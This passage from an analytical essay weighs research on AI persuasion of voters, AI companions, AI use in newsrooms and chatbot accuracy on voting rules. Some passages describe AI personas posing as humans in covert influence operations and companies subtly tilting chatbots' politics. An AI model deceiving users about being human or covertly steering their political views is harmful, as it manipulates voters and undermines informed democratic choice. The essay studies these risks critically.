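This weakens one of the essay's more hopeful arguments. Simon and Altay had suggested that LLMs may persuade best when the evidence supports their claims, because a chatbot that reduced belief in false conspiracy theories did not reduce belief in true ones. The later experiments suggest that a long list of plausible claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Béchard of Scientific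 American that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". Simon acknowledges in his Transformer article that some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

He also argues that people will discount information they disagree with and avoid chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and news outlets. The experiments give little support to the first claim. Participants in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and many changed their views anyway. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it posed as a human. Distrust may still stop people from starting a conversation, but the experiments could not measure that because all participants had agreed to take part.

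### The cost of reaching voters

In December 2025, Tal Feldman and Aneesh Pappu argued in MIT Technology Review that AI persuasion had become cheap enough to use on a whole country. They estimated that brief AI exchanges with all 174 million registered US voters would cost less than $1 million, or under 0.6 cents per voter. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* similarly describes chatbots as persuaders that work at low cost, in any language and at any hour.

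Simon thinks a future in which AI skews elections "isn't even close". His main objection to estimates like Feldman and Pappu's is the one he and his co-authors raised in 2023, that generating a message does not mean it reaches anyone.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. The ads cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, with about five cents going to running the chatbot and the rest to finding someone to talk to. At that price, a conversation with every registered voter would cost about $640 million, even if all of them were willing to talk.

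In a second trial, the researchers offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Even so, the researchers estimated that chatbots could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional ads. This comparison, which seems to contradict Simon, depends on treating ads and chatbots differently. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, but they assumed that a chatbot would keep its full effect. With the experts' median answer of 14%, winning over a voter with ads would cost about $7. To match that price, chatbots would have to be roughly seven to ten times as persuasive as they were in the 2025 study, and the newer models' lead over ads is much smaller than that.

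*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general version of this argument, noting that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

Simon also objects that researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots. Participants in the Science study could have left after two turns with their full fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests real interest. But they had already signed up for paid research. When Chen's team compared transcripts, the paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it would be hard to get people to talk for 14 minutes, the median in their policy experiments, without paying them.

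Text messaging may be a cheaper way to reach voters. American campaigns already send billions of texts per election cycle, and volunteers use them to hold conversations with voters. Campaigns now reportedly use AI for this too. This would require fewer volunteers and avoid the cost of ads, although voters could still ignore the texts. A field experiment could settle much of the dispute. A campaign would send its chatbot to a random sample of unpaid voters, and researchers would compare how those voters and everyone else voted.

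### From attitude points to votes

A simple calculation shows why reach matters so much. Suppose that 1% of a group of voters talk to a chatbot, and that each conversation moves attitudes by 3.9 points, as it did for likely Trump voters. The average for the whole group then moves by

$$0.01 \times 3.9 = 0.039 \text{ points}$$

which is far too little for a poll to detect.

A shift of a few points in someone's attitude toward a candidate changes their vote only if they were already close to undecided. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

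Effects found in surveys can also disappear in real campaigns. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Yet the professional canvassers in the contest with AI moved people's views on policy by 6.9 points in paid online chats. The two results concern different outcomes, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the chatbot experiments as election forecasts.

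Attitudes are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was the best way to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

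The effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. This is a problem for Simon's argument, which rests mainly on how hard it is to change people's minds. A campaign can also win by getting its own supporters to vote, and AI may be better at that than at converting opponents. However, signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting, and these participants were in a paid survey.

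Small effects matter more when an election is close. In a hypothetical election with five million voters and a margin of 10,000 votes, just over 5,000 people switching sides would change the winner. If 1% of voters talked to a chatbot, about one in ten of them would have to switch, but if 20% did, about one in 200 would be enough.

No campaign could easily buy that much reach, but the company behind a popular chatbot already has it. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and the companies that run them could decide which positions the chatbots argue for. Simon and Altay write that manipulation by AI companies "cannot be ruled out", but they expect people to notice and react against all but the subtlest attempts. That should deter crude propaganda, but a subtle tilt could be enough to change the result of the close election above.

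*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026) combines Simon's scepticism with a similar concern about control. The paper predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. It predicts that AI will matter more by making monitoring and content production easier for actors with few resources, and by letting states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into it.

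### AI companions and coordinated personas

AI companions could avoid the difficulty of reaching people, because their users come back on their own. Simon and Altay doubt that this will give companions much political influence. They argue that deep attachments to AI are still unusual and that even attached users know they are talking to a machine.

Simon and Altay's main argument compares AI companions with romantic partners. People tend to choose partners who already share their politics, and there is only limited evidence that they change their views much afterwards. When couples do grow more alike, shared circumstances such as income or children may explain it better than persuasion does. Simon and Altay therefore doubt that an AI companion would have more influence than a spouse. They expect AI companions to adapt to their users' views instead, which could reinforce those views.

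The comparison is useful but has two weaknesses. Couples who agree from the start have little to persuade each other about, so the stability of their views is weak evidence of what happens when a trusted companion disagrees. Partners also influence each other in different political directions, and across a country these effects largely cancel out. A companion app with a political slant would push all its users the same way, so even a small effect on each of them could add up.

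The experiments also suggest that a chatbot can persuade people without a close relationship, since it can change a stranger's mind in nine minutes. It is unknown whether a relationship would make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Daily conversations might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. But Simon and Altay cite a study in which more than 1.7 million Americans saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect than repeated ads.

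Coordinated AI personas are another way to reach people more cheaply. An operator could run many fake accounts that pose as ordinary people, join existing online groups and talk to members without paying for ads. This is close to what Simon and his co-authors called "entirely speculative" in 2023. It is less speculative now. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to talk with members of the public.

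Small groups can also use this technology. In the Science study, extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model without a large AI company's safeguards.

Simon and Altay reply that platforms and researchers frequently detect and expose large influence operations. However, the record leaves out any operations that nobody detected. Identity checks on social media would make fake accounts more expensive, and a persona still has to find people who want to talk about politics.

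An AI persona meant to pass as human also has to write like one, so it can't use the long, instant replies that made AI better than the debaters. But even with short, slow replies, AI matched debaters who had trained against it, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts at once.

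## AI in newsrooms and chatbots as a source of news

Simon's argument assumes that most people in democracies will keep getting their news from a few reliable outlets, but his research on those outlets is less reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), a report for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, he examined how AI is changing news organisations and, through them, the public arena. He uses this term for the shared media space where a society exchanges information and discusses common concerns.

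### What newsrooms use AI for

Simon interviewed 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, including the New York Times, the BBC and Der Spiegel. He also interviewed 36 experts from industry, universities and policy. The interviews ran from July 2021 to September 2023, most of them before 2023, so they mainly concern older systems rather than chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample includes no local news organisations, and Simon did not claim that his findings apply more widely. He first recruited people who worked on AI. They know the systems well but may have a stake in their success.

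Publishers adopted AI because the technology had improved, competitors were using it, and the hype made it hard to ignore, but above all because the news business was short of money. A former manager in Germany said the industry was asking, "What's going to save us?"

The clearest gains came from dull tasks, especially transcription. A German editor said that an hour-long interview took three or four hours to type up by hand but 15 minutes with AI. A British investigative reporter used fuzzy matching, which finds similar but not identical names or entries, to search large collections of documents for signs of corruption and tax evasion. Many commercial publishers also used dynamic paywalls, which predict from a reader's behaviour how likely they are to subscribe and adjust how much they can read for free. Interviewees estimated that these paywalls turned 2% to 10% more readers into subscribers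 than a random policy would, though Simon could not verify the figures.

AI helped little with other tasks. One British interviewee found that checking an AI summary sometimes took longer than writing one. The time saved did not necessarily go into deeper reporting, either. A British editor joked that journalists need not fear for their jobs, because "we've got more journalism for you to do."

Simon called the use of AI in newsrooms a "retooling" of the news. AI gives publishers new tools, but they still have to find information, turn it into news, reach an audience and make money. He also described it as "rationalisation", the sociologist Max Weber's term for organising life around efficiency, predictability and calculation. An editor who once ranked stories by instinct may now also receive an estimate of how well each story should be doing. Simon told the Columbia Journalism Review in a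 *Q&A* (2024) that rationalisation reduces people's freedom to decide by gut feeling.

Simon's claim that AI is retooling journalism is hard to disprove. A publisher that replaced half its reporters with AI would still need information, an audience and money, so his definition would still cover it. The claim could therefore hold even if AI changed a great deal for journalists and readers. Simon wrote that AI was already mature enough to replace some jobs, and that managers' decisions would determine whether it improved journalism.

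### Dependence on technology companies

A manager at a large British news organisation told Simon, "You can't use AI without using these companies in some way." The Tow report gives many examples. The Washington Post uses an Amazon tool to turn scanned documents into searchable data. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, moved its online services to Microsoft's cloud and uses Google's AI to predict which articles will work best behind its paywall. Few publishers can afford the computing power to build such systems or match the salaries technology companies pay engineers.

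This dependence can lead to lock-in. Once a publisher has built its tools around one company's services, switching is slow and expensive, so the publisher may stay even if the supplier raises its prices or changes its terms. Suppliers can also withdraw a service. The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times used Graphiq, a company that made interactive graphics with the help of AI, until Amazon bought it in 2017 and stopped offering the service to newsrooms. Losing a system that runs the archive or the paywall would do much more damage than losing graphics.

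Some interviewees were relaxed about relying on the big suppliers. A British data manager said AI had become cheap and widely available, and did not mind who owned it "as long as the price is right and the competition works". This is a good answer to the worry about prices, particularly because most of the publishers used more than one of these suppliers.

Simon's argument does not address the fact that the technology companies supplying AI to publishers also compete with them for readers. A manager at a German publisher said about two-thirds of its online audience came from search, and 90% of that through Google, which means about 60% of the whole audience came through Google. Some publishers feared that AI answers could make them lose half of their search audience. For the German publisher, that would be about a third of its online audience. Publishers may also be helping these competitors,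 because technology companies can use news content and customers' data to improve their AI.

### What changed by 2025

In *Rationalisation of the news*, published in New Media & Society, Simon (2025) analysed 143 interviews at 34 publishers, including 22 interviews conducted after ChatGPT's release. He still concluded that AI was retooling the news, but found that generative AI had spread the use of AI through the newsroom, whereas earlier systems had mattered more on the business side.

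He also distinguished between using AI to do a job faster and using it to do something that used to be impractical. One American organisation successfully trained a neural network to find laws hidden in congressional bills, which gave reporters a new subject to cover. Simon argued that AI gives technology companies and senior managers more control over the news, but acknowledged that his interviews could not show how large any of the effects were.

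In March 2025, Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, brought together about 80 media leaders from Britain and the rest of Europe in London. In *No Turning Back*, his report on the meeting, Simon wrote that the organisations there had moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely. Reuters, for example, had halved the time between receiving a press release and sending an alert to its clients.

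The report is gloomier about jobs and income than the Tow study. Executives mostly promised that AI would assist journalists, but Simon doubted this would last, and he heard more than one admission that some jobs would be lost. Ed Roussel, head of digital at The Times, said fewer readers were arriving from other sites and that people click on links in chatbots much less often than in Google Search. Simon called the evidence of falling clicks anecdotal, and nobody had yet conclusively measured the effect on news. The executives also had a reason to stress their losses, because they were seeking payment from AI companies for using their articles.

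Many of them hoped to keep readers through original reporting that AI cannot copy. Simon was not convinced, because he saw no conclusive evidence that most people prefer news made by humans or would pay for it.

By 2025, "retooling" still described work inside newsrooms fairly well, but not what might happen to their business. A publisher with excellent tools can still go bankrupt if readers get its reporting from a chatbot. The conclusion about jobs is also becoming outdated, because AI has improved a great deal since the London meeting.

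### How this affects the misinformation argument

The 2023 article treats established news outlets as a safeguard against misinformation, but the Tow study warns that AI may reduce those outlets' independence, income and visibility. A loss of reliable news would lower the threshold in the 20-to-100 calculation even if nobody produced more misinformation. The threshold was 19 for someone whose news is 5% misinformation, and it would fall to 9.5 if half the reliable items that person sees disappeared and nothing replaced them.

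Simon's two positions are still compatible, because AI fakes may persuade few people while AI search slowly weakens the news business. *Don't Panic (Yet)* acknowledges that AI could crowd out authoritative sources, though Simon and Altay say research has yet to confirm this. AI could also strengthen publishers that use it to improve their finances or reporting. But Simon expects large international publishers to benefit most, because they can afford to experiment and can negotiate with AI companies. The safeguard is probably weakest at local newspapers, which his interviews left out.

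Simon goes further in his later opinion article for Transformer, arguing that irresponsible use of AI by governments, politicians, social media platforms and news organisations could harm democracy more than deliberate attempts to sway elections, even if the institutions mean well. People in many countries already dislike such uses and expect AI to make these institutions worse. They might lose trust in the news because they believe AI has degraded it, whether or not it has.

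Simon's prediction that people may lose trust in newspapers and ministries that use AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The surveys he relies on measure what people expect, not whether anyone has lost trust because a newspaper or ministry used AI. His prediction needs the same better evidence that he rightly asks of people who predict that AI will swing elections. His interviews are also somewhat reassuring, since several editors were limiting their use of AI to protect their reputations. One said that the newsroom did not want to publish "junk" like BuzzFeed's or CNET's.

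### False answers to honest questions

If chatbots replace some visits to news sites, the accuracy of their answers matters a great deal. *Don't Panic (Yet)* discusses the accidental errors that the 2023 article set aside. By then, Simon had helped test chatbots on the 2024 elections. They often gave wrong or misleading answers about the European Parliament elections and did somewhat better on the British election.

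Simon and Altay concede that chatbots often give a single answer, while search engines offer a choice of sources, and that chatbots can sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong. Their main reply is that friends, relatives and colleagues also make mistakes, and people usually cope without changing their political views much. They add that people come across other information anyway, and that developers can provide links or fixed answers to important questions such as when an election takes place.

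The comparison with friends works better for political opinions than for voting rules. People's loyalties and earlier beliefs help them resist a false story about their favourite candidate. But they may have no reason to doubt a wrong registration deadline, and can lose the chance to vote even if their political views stay the same.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June on questions about voting in ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 12% were outdated or wrong in ways that could mislead a voter, and most of the rest left out useful details. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

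The models handled familiar misinformation much better. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as those about voting by noncitizens, the models refuted the claims 91% of the time in English and endorsed them only 1% of the time. This supports Simon's view that chatbots need not spread political falsehoods. The models' remaining problems mostly involve mundane, local and recently changed rules.

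The test probably overstates the national error rate, because the researchers chose several states for their changing rules or legal disputes. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer products.

The models shared some errors. A court had ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left out the date or written the wrong one, but all six models gave the old rule in at least one language. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to resolve a problem with their signature. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's error, so asking it is a weaker check than asking a second friend, since friends tend to make different mistakes.

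A test closer to the midterms produced similar results. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. NPR was covering a study by the Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics from seven AI products were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

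Other tests produced higher figures. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. An answer can contain an error without misleading anyone about how to vote, so this figure is compatible with the lower ones. Chatbots also seem to have improved. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a test from early 2024, most of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The tests used different methods, so their results can't be compared precisely.

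Few people use chatbots mainly for news, but the number is growing. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a 2024 survey of six countries in which 5% of people had used generative AI to get the latest news, and the Reuters Institute's much larger 2025 Digital News Report, which put the figure at 7%. De la Fuente and colleagues report that about 10% of Americans got news from chatbots in 2026, while 60% said they read AI summaries in search results. Young people are more willing to ask chatbots about politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, reports that 21% of voters under 35 planned to seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65.

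Even low error rates can affect many people at this scale. Suppose that one in ten of the 174 million registered US voters asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, and that 5.9% of the answers could mislead them. About a million people would then receive such an answer:

$$174{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.059 \approx 1{,}030{,}000$$

Most people who get a wrong answer about voting from a chatbot would probably still vote successfully, because they would check the answer, see a reminder elsewhere or already know the rule. To change a result, the errors would also have to hurt one side more than the other. However, the errors are not evenly distributed. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, 18% of answers in Spanish were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English.

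The harm also depends on what people would have consulted instead. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, made this point in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), noting that search engines were never perfectly useful or neutral either. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Simon and Altay similarly suggest that chatbots with web access are probably more accurate, on average, than some of the sources people rely on. A voter who asks a chatbot instead of a badly informed friend may be better off, but is probably worse off if the chatbot replaces a visit to an official election website.

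Links could reduce that loss, but Simon and Altay acknowledge that users often don't follow them. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

Chatbots can also get the source wrong. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes an older test in which eight AI search tools had to identify news articles and credit their publishers. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. Simon expects people to protect themselves by judging where information comes from, which is hard to do when a chatbot credits the wrong publisher.
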